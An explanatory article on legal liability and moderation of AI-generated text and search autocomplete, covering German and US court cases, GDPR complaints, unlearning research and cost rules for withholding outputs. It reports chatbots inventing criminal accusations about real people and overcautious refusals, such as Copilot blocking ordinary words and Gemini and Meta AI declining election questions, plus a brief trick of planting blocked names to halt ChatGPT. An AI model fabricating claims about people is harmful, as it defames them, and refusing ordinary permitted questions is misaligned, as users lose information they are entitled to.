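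European trademark law applies only if a company actively controls how the mark appears and uses it in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that Google did neither. The content depended on which published information matched the user's request, and there was no sign that Google favoured its advertisers' pages. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user would understand that Google had merely created "a new search result format", even if an overview did not expressly refer to its sources. The perfume seller's claim under unfair competition law also failed, because it does not compete with a search engine.

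Commentators disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), considers them "not necessarily contradictory". It argues that both courts asked whether the text looked like Google's own statement, and that the perfume answers largely stayed within the ordinary search results while the Munich overview went beyond them. Grünecker thinks the courts took markedly different views of a search engine's role, and finds the Berlin court's view closer to how AI search works in practice. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls the difference a contradiction.

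The outcomes are compatible. A company can make a false statement about a publisher without using anyone's trademark, and the Berlin case involved no invented accusation. The Berlin judges' reasoning about control is also at least partly compatible with Munich's. Google designs the system that writes overviews, as the Munich judges pointed out, but it doesn't decide which perfume sellers a given overview will name.

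The two courts' accounts of the reader are harder to reconcile. The Munich court described a reader who saw a complete statement and had no reason to check it, while the Berlin court described one who saw a summary of other people's pages. These views would lead to different results for an overview that accurately repeated a newspaper's false accusation and linked to the article. The Berlin judges might treat the overview as a search result, and the Munich judges might treat it as Google's own words.

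The Berlin ruling does not restore the notice rule for overviews, although The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* describes it as limiting Google to indirect liability. The perfume company had told the court its case was not about whether Google failed to act after learning of a violation, so the judges did not decide that.

On 12 June 2026, Google said that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", as Foo reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder expects the company to cite the Berlin decision. Connor of the broadcaster DW noted that the Munich ruling was not yet final, and no court seems to have decided an appeal since. The publisher can enforce the order in the meantime.

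The Munich order is only provisional, so under German procedure that dispute can't go to the Federal Court of Justice. A case from Hamm might take the question there. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a court in Hamm relied on unfair competition law in May 2026 to impose a similar duty and allowed an appeal to the federal court. He also cites a Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to something a chatbot made up, and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted in principle that there can be liability for AI Overviews. He sees the German courts converging, but he doesn't discuss the Berlin decision.

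### American lawsuits over generated text

PPC Land reported in *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* that Americans had filed at least six defamation suits over AI-written text in about two years. The table shows four of the best known.

| Lawsuit | What the claimant says the AI falsely claimed | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | He had been accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025, before a trial |
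| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state had sued it over deceptive sales | In federal court in July 2025, with no known ruling on liability |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after the two sides had gathered evidence. According to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), one reason was that a reasonable reader in the circumstances could not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular output would probably be false. The warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia,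 but the argument that users know to be careful failed in Munich. One difference is that the Georgia judge had evidence about what a particular reader saw and believed.

Wolf River's complaint resembles the Munich publisher's. The company, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, some said they had found through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The state had never sued it. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that the attorney general's case was against several other solar companies. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the sites Google cited supported the accusation. If the company can prove its account, it will have much better evidence of harm than most claimants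 in cases over search suggestions, who seldom know who saw the words or what those people did next.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had already sued Meta, filed a $15 million suit against Google in October 2025 over 22 statements, including invented criminal convictions and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. The statements date from August to October 2025, more than a year after Google had merged Bard, its earlier chatbot, into Gemini. But Google's spokesman said the claims mostly concerned errors by Bard that the company had "addressed in 2023", PPC Land reported in *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard.

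Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, but her ruling is weak evidence that Starbuck will win. At this stage, Delaware law requires a judge to assume that a claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether the claim could succeed. Adams therefore accepted, for now, Starbuck's report that Google's AI had said it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the AI's statement while calling the AI a habitual liar. The objection is a good one because a chatbot normally can't look up what it has told other users, so the figure may be invented. Adams also postponed considering Google's warnings to users because she had no evidence of what they contained or who had seen them.

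### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

None of these cases has answered this question. When Walters's suit survived an early challenge in January 2024, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) noted that it was still undetermined whether Section 230 covers generative AI. OpenAI later won on ordinary defamation grounds. In the Starbuck case, Google asked for dismissal on grounds of harm, publication and fault, but not Section 230. For the purposes of that request, it assumed that AI output can be defamatory.

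The case for protection often starts with autocomplete. A suggestion such as "millbrook mayor fraud" comes from people's searches, even though a program selects it. In 2014 a federal trial court in New Jersey accepted in Obado v. Magedson that a search engine does not lose its protection by generating suggestions automatically. A language model also predicts text from what people have written, in reply to a user's request. On this view, it is a more powerful version of the same tool, and the company did not choose to accuse Wolf River of deceiving customers, just as it did not choose to accuse the mayor.

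Supporters can also point to O'Kroley, in which Google kept its protection even though the excerpt it showed was misleading. American courts usually ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and running a general tool that treats every subject alike usually doesn't count as such a contribution.

Volokh and Bambauer disagree, arguing in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The exception for companies that help to create content supports this view. In O'Kroley, every word of the excerpt came from someone else's page, but according to Wolf River, none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. If so, the model added the part that made the text defamatory, and it is hard to identify anyone else who could have provided it.

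The New Jersey ruling also makes most sense for autocomplete suggestions that reflect what people have searched for or published. If a model invents a suggestion that nobody has typed, the objection to protecting a chatbot's answer also applies to that suggestion. The important difference is therefore whether the system repeats existing text or invents it, whatever the product is called.

Another argument for protection is practical. No company can review every sentence its model writes, and one that fears lawsuits may make the model refuse to discuss named people at all. Grünecker raises a similar concern that the Munich ruling could encourage overly restrictive moderation. But a company without Section 230 would not automatically pay for every error, since American defamation law generally requires some fault. OpenAI, for example, defeated Walters's claim without relying on Section 230.

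Section 230 usually protects the service but leaves the person who wrote the words liable. If a model invents an accusation, nobody else wrote the words, so protecting the service leaves the victim with no one to sue, a problem that worried the judges in Munich. The argument against protection therefore seems stronger for invented claims. Protection is much easier to justify when a model quotes a web page word for word, and an accurate paraphrase of a false article falls somewhere in between.

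In Bouck, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's AI advertising tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. The law firm Katten notes in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

### What a complaint could prove

Complaints could become important in the United States if Section 230 does not apply. A public figure such as Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove this about the people responsible for the publication. That is difficult with a language model, because usually nobody at the company has read a sentence before the user sees it. A complaint that the company ignored could help prove actual malice. It would also help a private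 person or business, who usually has to prove only carelessness.

Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly. He posted about Bard's false statements in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His written complaints reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 disputed statements appeared on 14 August. Adams thought the complaints might have identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff might have done nothing, which would be evidence of actual malice.

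She had not seen the complaints, so their contents could matter a great deal. Someone who complains about a search suggestion can name the exact words. But in 2023 Starbuck objected that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist, and by October 2025 he was objecting to an invented shooting. A complaint about the white supremacist claim shows that Google knew its system produced falsehoods about him. Adams did not have to decide whether it also shows knowledge or recklessness about the shooting claim.

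## Can a harmful output be removed after a complaint?

A search company can usually remove a reported autocomplete suggestion, and anyone can check that it is gone by typing the prefix again. The developer of a language model can block a false claim or make it rarer, but can seldom show that the model won't repeat it. An order not to repeat an accusation, such as the Munich court's order to Google, is therefore much harder to obey for AI-written answers than for suggestions.

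### What there is to remove

Suppose autocomplete suggests "millbrook mayor fraud" and the mayor complains. The search company can add the query and its close variants to a blocklist. The mayor can then check whether the suggestion is gone by typing "millbrook mayor" on a few devices. Another wording may still appear, as happened in Cologne when users added the letter "b" to a businessman's name. But it will be a short phrase that she can also report.

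Suppose a chatbot tells people that the mayor was convicted of fraud. The same internal numbers produce this sentence and everything else the model writes, so there is no stored entry to delete. The next answer may say that she "went to prison over missing council funds", which a filter for the first sentence would miss.

Checking is also harder. If 1 in 50 answers about the mayor contains the accusation and she asks 20 times, she has about a 67 percent chance of never seeing it. She would have to ask 149 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, while about 200 of every 10,000 people who ask will read it. This calculation assumes that everyone words the question as she does.

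### Reporting a suggestion

To report a suggestion in Google's Android app, a user types the query, holds a finger on the suggestion and taps "Report this". Google says it will consider the report but "might not remove the prediction". It has a separate form for suggestions that a user thinks are illegal. Someone who may later sue probably has good reason to use this form, since in countries with notice-based liability, the company's liability depends heavily on when it learned of the problem. Google doesn't promise in its instructions to reply or to explain its decision.

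Few people seem to find the tools for reporting suggestions. *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Jhaver, 2026) reports interviews with 20 regular search engine users about how they understood moderation. They valued reporting, but all agreed that the tools were very hard to find. They wanted regular updates on their reports, an explanation of the outcome and access to the sources behind each suggestion.

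The participants broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. They held the companies mainly responsible, and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They found it much harder to decide what should be removed in less obvious cases. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the complaint that the button is hard to find is plausible because it appears only after a long press.

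Many participants also wanted personal controls, such as word filters and ways to mute a subject. These would help someone who finds certain suggestions distressing, but not the mayor, because everyone else would still see the accusation.

Some people prefer warnings to removal. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), a survey of 398 American adults about search results, the most popular measure was telling users that content might be misleading or offensive, and the least popular was removing results completely. Suppressing an autocomplete suggestion is milder than removing a search result, so the survey may underestimate support for it. A warning label beside the suggestion "millbrook mayor fraud" would still display the accusation.

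### Ofcom's measures on suggestions

Large search engines in Britain have a legal reason to offer a reporting tool. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet the Act's duties. A company that follows a code counts as complying. It may use another method, but must keep a record of how that method meets the duty.

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a consolidated draft, and its *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* each contain a measure on "predictive search suggestions", or autocomplete suggestions.

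| | Illegal content | Protection of children |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines covered | General ones with more than 7 million monthly UK users | The same, where children can use autocomplete |
| What users can report | Suggestions that lead towards the most serious kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism or child abuse material | Suggestions that lead towards content harmful to children, such as pornography or encouragement of suicide |
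| What the company should do if it finds a clear and material risk | Stop showing the suggestion to anyone in the UK | Stop showing it in parts of the service that children can use |

Ofcom issued its first illegal content codes in March 2025, according to the UK government. The children's code for search took effect on 25 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force*. Ofcom has since proposed changes to both and sent them to the government on 16 November 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). The June 2026 draft, which includes planned amendments not yet in force, still has the measure on search suggestions.

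The measure's test is where a suggestion may lead, much like Bing's test for low-authority pages. "Are women evil" could stay if the pages it brings up are lawful. So could "millbrook mayor fraud", because defamation is a civil matter, not one of the crimes the measure covers. TikTok's search box, which showed sexualised suggestions to accounts set up as 13-year-olds, falls outside the measure because it does not search the wider internet, though TikTok has other duties under the Act.

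The measure is also narrower than Google's own practice. It requires action only on the reported suggestion, while Google says it removes close variants too. It also doesn't require the company to tell people what happened to their report, which Jhaver's participants wanted. The children's code does more to help people find out how to report. Under that code, services that pose several kinds of risk to children should publish instructions for reporting suggestions, including a section for children that uses pictures, video, sound or interactive elements.

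### Do these duties reach chatbots?

The Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, such as those that search the internet, but not chatbots that write their own answers without searching the live internet and don't let users share them. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

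The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament that year. Even then, the duties would cover only illegal content, and a false statement about the mayor would usually not be illegal. The measure on suggestions covers only queries offered in the search field, so it would not apply to a chatbot's answer.

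On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which retrieves information, including from the web, and combines it into an answer.

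OpenAI has to meet the strictest duties in that law by January 2027. It must assess the risks of its service every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, so false accusations could well be among them. OpenAI must also give data to approved researchers, who might then be able to measure how often such accusations occur. But these duties concern the service as a whole, so they don't give the mayor a way to have one answer removed.

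### A wrong birthday and a list of blocked names

Data protection law looks more promising for her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. Unlike a defamation claim, such a demand doesn't depend on damage to anyone's reputation.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. OpenAI had told him it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date. According to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*, noyb claims in the complaint that OpenAI will not correct such output and will only try to filter or block requests tied to the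 name.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer", breaking off with an error message whenever it was about to write it. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Edwards, 2024, Ars Technica) listed several other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact reported it. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

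The same names caused no trouble when developers accessed OpenAI's models directly, so the block was almost certainly a separate filter around ChatGPT and not something the models had learned. It worked much like an autocomplete blocklist. It stopped the false accusations, such as the claim that Brian Hood was a criminal, by preventing ChatGPT from writing the names of the people accused.

But the filter on Brian Hood's name also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about him, or about anyone else with that name. A teacher with a student called Brian Hood could not use ChatGPT to sort the class register. Edwards also described how someone could exploit the filter by putting one of the blocked names in faint text in an image, or on a web page, so that ChatGPT would stop working when it tried to process the material. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and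 it soon restored that name.

A narrower filter could check whether an answer links Hood with bribery, but he was a witness in the bribery case, so the filter would have to distinguish "Hood reported the bribery" from "Hood took part in the bribery" in any wording or language. A second language model could probably do this quite well today, but it would have to run on every answer that mentions him.

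### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

noyb's second complaint concerned a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence, Fortune (2025) reports. None of it had happened.

ChatGPT later stopped giving that answer. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI had updated the model, but noyb still wanted the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that the false data may remain in the system, and that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

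Regulators have not settled whether a language model contains personal data that could be deleted. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a model does not store personal data as such, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said the answer depends on the model. The Hamburg position has practical appeal in Holmen's case because it focuses on whether ChatGPT still generates text calling him a murderer, which testers can measure at least roughly.

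Neither complaint has led to a decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a European base deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is based, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birthday case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025, and it was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025. That case was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after it began, according to noyb.

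noyb (2025) objects to the transfer. It argues that the Irish company has no control over the language model and calls it "probably just a pro forma office", opened so that OpenAI could benefit from a slow regulator. That is an accusation by one side, though the delay does nothing to weaken it.

Other European cases do little to help the two men. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, mostly over how it had collected data and informed people. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls it the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT was launched. The article also says regulators have achieved more through pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training.

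### Tying answers to sources

By the time of the Holmen complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person. This probably explains much of the improvement. Giving a model pages about someone, which developers call grounding, leaves fewer gaps for it to fill with guesses. If one of those pages is wrong, the error also has a source that someone can correct.

For the mayor, grounding makes removal a little more like removal in search. If the chatbot takes its claim from a newspaper article, its next answer should change without retraining once the newspaper corrects the article and the search engine collects the new version. She can also check whether the cited page contains the claim.

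Grounding a model's answers in search results doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Munich overviews had links beside them and still made accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. A model may also skip the search, or find nothing about an obscure person and fall back on its own guesses. Publicity about a false accusation can also add it to the sources a model searches. The web now has many articles that contain both Holmen's name and the word "murder". Similarly, Michael Trkulja's autocomplete suggestions came to include his lawsuits against Google. A good model will explain that the accusation was false, but a poor summary might leave that out.

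### Training a model to forget

A more thorough remedy would be to change the model itself. Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. In the simplest version, developers run ordinary training in reverse on the text they want the model to forget, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make that text less likely. At the same time, they continue normal training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities.

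Several studies have found that unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than erase it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be worked out from the retraining material. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the unlearned facts must still have been in the weights.

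Someone who only chats with a model can't retrain it, so this result matters most for open models. Another weakness could affect ordinary chatbots, because companies often round a model's internal numbers to save memory, a step called quantization. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for removing knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83 percent after heavy rounding.

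These unlearning methods change each number in the model only slightly, to protect the model's other knowledge. If unlearning moves a number from 0.52 to 0.54 and the company then rounds to one decimal place, the result is 0.5 either way. A developer who tests the full model and then releases a rounded one could therefore bring back a claim they had removed. Newer methods may last longer, but the finding is a good reason to test the exact version the public will use.

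Leaving the text out of training is much more durable than trying to remove it afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so a chatbot trained this way could repeat an accusation it found through a web search. Developers also can't train a large model from scratch for each complaint. At best they could collect complaints and filter the data for the next model.

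All these methods depend on the model having learned the claim from some text. Nobody had written that Holmen killed his children, so there was no text to filter out or unlearn. Removing the accurate information the model has learned about him could even make false claims more likely, if the model still answered questions about him.

Invented claims may call for a different kind of training, which teaches a model to recognise when it has little information about someone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and found that it declined by default to answer questions about people, but that a familiar name switched this default off. Some false answers seemed to arise when a name was familiar enough to switch off the default but the model had almost no other information about the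 person. Correcting this would help people who have never complained, which no blocklist can do. It would not help the mayor if the model had learned the accusation from a source and treated it as true.

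## When does saying nothing do harm?

In its 2020 post on autocomplete, Google argues that suppressing a prediction does users little harm, because they can still type the full query and see the same search results. Chatbot users have no similar way to get around a refusal.

### A rule for when to withhold

A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an output has a probability p of being harmful. Showing a harmful output costs H, and showing a good one is worth V. On average, showing the output is then worth (1 − p)V − pH, while withholding it is worth nothing. Withholding is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)V, which simplifies to:

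p > V / (H + V)

The values below are invented.

| Output | Cost of harm (H) | Value if good (V) | Withhold if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search suggestion | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Chatbot answer | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Chatbot answer that might help someone make a weapon | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

An autocomplete suggestion saves only a few keystrokes, so even a 2 percent chance that it defames the mayor of Millbrook is enough reason to drop it. If a chatbot refused every question that had a 2 percent chance of leading to a harmful answer, it would turn away 49 people with harmless questions for every harmful answer it prevented. The last row shows that a low threshold can still make sense for a chatbot if the possible harm is grave enough.

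The rule adds up the total harm regardless of whom it affects. If a search engine shows nothing after "muslims are", each user loses a few seconds, but the loss falls mostly on people looking for information about Muslims, many of them Muslim themselves. The rule also works only if the company knows p, and filters often estimate it incorrectly.

The rule also ignores the harm that showing nothing can do. People may take an empty list as a sign that the company is hiding something, or they may turn to a worse source. If this harm is S, the threshold rises to (V + S) / (H + V). With S at 10, the threshold for the search suggestion rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

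### Can people simply finish typing?

Audits found that Google offered no suggestions about gay or bisexual people, but they didn't measure what users lost as a result. Someone who wants to ask why gay teenagers are so often bullied can still type the question. However, people also use suggestions to find out what there is to ask, and a user without an exact question in mind won't know what is missing.

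Evidence from China suggests that many people don't finish typing their searches. In December 2021, the Chinese government made Bing switch off suggestions there for 30 days. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured how often people made the searches Bing had been suggesting. Among the suggested queries about onions, watermelons and durians, the longer ones lost the most searches. During the four weeks without suggestions, Bing recorded no searches for its suggested queries about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

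Citizen Lab offered these cases as illustrations, not as a rigorous test. Some users probably typed a shorter query and reached the same pages. Bing's suggestions about Falun Gong were also mostly hostile, such as one about when the state had banned the "cult", so fewer searches for them may have done no harm. The figures still show that people who can type a query don't always do so.

### Missing Chinese names in North America

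The same researchers had set out to learn whose names Bing suppressed. They collected names from Wikipedia articles with at least 1,000 views in a month and typed each one into Bing in three ways: without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. They counted a name as suppressed only if Bing never suggested it and people had searched for it at least 35 times in six months. The search threshold excluded most names that were too obscure to be suggested.

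With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met this test, and 30 of them were politically sensitive in China. In a random sample of 120 names that Bing did suggest, only 11 were politically sensitive. The most searched of the suppressed names was Zhang Gaoli, a retired vice premier whom the tennis player Peng Shuai had accused of sexual assault the month before. Suggestions for his name were missing when people outside China had most reason to look him up.

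Microsoft told Citizen Lab that it had found and fixed a misconfiguration that kept valid suggestions from appearing. The next day, the researchers typed all 366 dates of the year in words. In the American version of Bing, only "june fourth", the date of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, produced no suggestions.

Chance can't plausibly explain these results, but they don't show that Microsoft meant to censor Americans. The set of suppressed names changed over time, and Bing's American suggestions overlapped heavily with its Chinese ones, so rules written for China may have affected American suggestions through a shared system. Some of the same gaps appeared in DuckDuckGo and the Windows search box, which use Bing's suggestions.

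Most of the names in English letters that Bing suppressed had nothing to do with China. About two thirds belonged to a category the researchers called eroticism, which covered performers in pornography but also famous victims of leaked nude photographs. It also suppressed the names of Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of their first name.

### Accusations of political bias

In June 2016, while people were arguing over "Crooked Hillary", a SourceFed video showed that Google completed "hillary clinton cri" with "crime reform" and "crisis", while Bing and Yahoo offered "crimes". A Fox News analyst said that Google was filtering out such searches to help Clinton. Google answered that its filter applied the same rules to everyone's name.

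Graves (2016), in *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton’s problems?*, tested this accusation by trying other names. Google gave no suggestions for "cri" after the names of Casey Anthony and George Zimmerman, both acquitted in well-known murder cases, and none for "Donald Trump fraud", but "Donald Trump rac" brought up arguably offensive ones. Graves rated the accusation mostly false.

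A few searches can't rule out favouritism, but a filter that missed some suggestions explains the pattern better. Google's Matt Cutts pointed out that typing "hillary in" brought up "hillary indictment" as the first suggestion, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2016). A company trying to protect Clinton would hardly have left that suggestion in place. The filter was probably better at recognising her full name.

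A more damaging dispute followed in 2024, after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July. Two weeks later, Google still completed "assassination attempt on" with Ronald Reagan and Bob Marley but not Trump. Elon Musk posted a screenshot of Google suggesting "President Donald Duck" for "President Donald" and accused the company of a "search ban". Posts making similar claims drew more than a million likes and shares, according to AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024).

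Roytburg (2024) reports in *Google responds to Elon Musk’s accusations of a ‘search ban’ on Trump* that she could not reproduce Musk's result. She got no suggestions for "President Donald" or "President Biden". Google told her that the missing assassination suggestions came from its protections against political violence, and that nobody had removed them by hand. It said a separate fault was affecting the names of past presidents and the vice president.

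Google told Senator Roger Marshall in a letter that the filter covered "hypothetical political violence against current figures", according to Fox Business' *Google execs pressed to testify after admitting Trump assassination attempt search omissions*. A letter from Marshall's office (2024) quotes Google's admission to a House committee that the results "should have appeared, but didn't".

Suppressing "assassination attempt on trump" was sensible on 12 July. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, told Roytburg that suggesting such an attack before it happened would have encouraged violence. A day later the same words described the biggest news story in the country. The suggestion was now more useful and its likely harm was lower, but Google's filter still treated it as it had before the attack.

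VERIFY found that Google did not suggest "Biden assassination attempt" or "Harris assassination attempt" either. This fits Google's explanation but only weakly supports it. Neither Biden nor Harris had just survived a shooting, so far fewer people would have been searching for those phrases. Two computer scientists told AP that outsiders would find it extremely hard to prove bias. That difficulty also makes it hard for an honest company to show that it isn't biased.

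Google faced political consequences for the missing suggestions even though the search results were intact. Marshall wanted Google's chief executive to testify before a Senate committee. The House Oversight Committee announced a separate investigation in *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024).

Suspicion of this kind may also weaken support for moderation. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, 84 percent of respondents supported telling users that a search result might be misleading, and 58 percent supported removing it. For offensive results, 85 percent supported a notice and 43 percent supported removal, while 41 percent opposed removal. People who believed search engines were free of political and business influence were more likely to support removal. The survey can't show which belief came first, but a company that wants people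 to accept its removals has reason to explain them.

### Blocklists in Gmail and code assistants

Blocklists also limit products that write new text. In 2018 Gmail introduced Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. When a Google researcher typed that he was meeting an investor, the program suggested a follow-up question that referred to the investor as "him". That November, Reuters reported that Google had tried several fixes and then stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns.

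The ban also blocks the suggestion "her" in an email that has already called the investor Mrs Shah. But typing a pronoun takes a second, a wrong guess can insult the reader, and Google said the ban affected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions. As with search autocomplete, a missing suggestion in Smart Compose does little harm, so the cost rule supports Google's choice.

The case for a blocklist is weaker for GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded much of a list of 1,170 terms that Copilot would not process or produce. Besides slurs, the list included "Israel", "Palestine" and "communist", which might appear in a program that handles maps or history lessons. Programmers later complained on GitHub's forum that Copilot stopped working in code that contained the word "gender", an ordinary column heading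 in a medical database.

When Copilot withholds a completion, a programmer can keep typing, as a search user can, but may have to write twenty lines instead of two words. If Copilot stops without an explanation, the programmer may also waste time looking for a fault. As coding assistants take on whole tasks, each output becomes more valuable, and a blocklist that was tolerable for short completions becomes harder to justify.

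### When chatbots avoid politics

After the shooting in Butler, Meta's AI assistant told users that it could not provide information about the event. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), a Meta vice president, explained that Meta had programmed this reply because the assistant's training data predated the shooting and early reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories. He acknowledged that the company should have updated the reply sooner. In a small number of cases, the assistant answered anyway and sometimes claimed that the shooting had never happened.

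Meta had a good reason for silence at first. Its assistant was evidently capable of denying a shooting that had killed a spectator, which is worse than giving no answer. But the case for refusing weakened as reliable reports accumulated, much as it did for Google's suggestions. Meta's users also lost more than Google's, because Google users could still find plenty of news articles by typing the whole query, while Meta's assistant gave no answer at all.

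Google's chatbot Gemini also declined questions about the shooting, replying that it could not help "on elections and political figures right now", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. Google had restricted Gemini's answers on elections earlier that year "out of an abundance of caution", according to Field, in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. The restriction applied equally to questions about how to vote and questions about whether a candidate was alive.

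Answering a question about one politician but not another causes suspicion here as well. Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results* reports that in 2025 Google showed no AI Overview for "is trump in cognitive decline" but did show one for the same question about Joe Biden. Google said that its systems decide automatically when an overview would be useful and are not always consistent, and that its conversational AI Mode may show only links for current events. That could explain the difference, because Trump was in office and Biden was not. But Google did not give that as the reason, so users have to guess.

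In a larger test, researchers saw Google withdraw answers about elections. States United, an American group that works on election administration, was collecting AI Overviews for *AI and Elections* (2026) on questions such as how to register to vote. Around 2 February 2026, many of the overviews turned into plain lists of links. The overviews had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the lists averaged nine words and 9.6 links. Spot checks suggested that Google still wrote summaries on other subjects.

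Before the change, 55.6 percent of the overviews mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. This overstates the loss, because the lists still contained between one and two links to government pages on average. But the text explaining which page to use was gone. The researchers had found no factual errors in that round of testing, so the summaries Google withdrew seem to have been accurate, though often incomplete.

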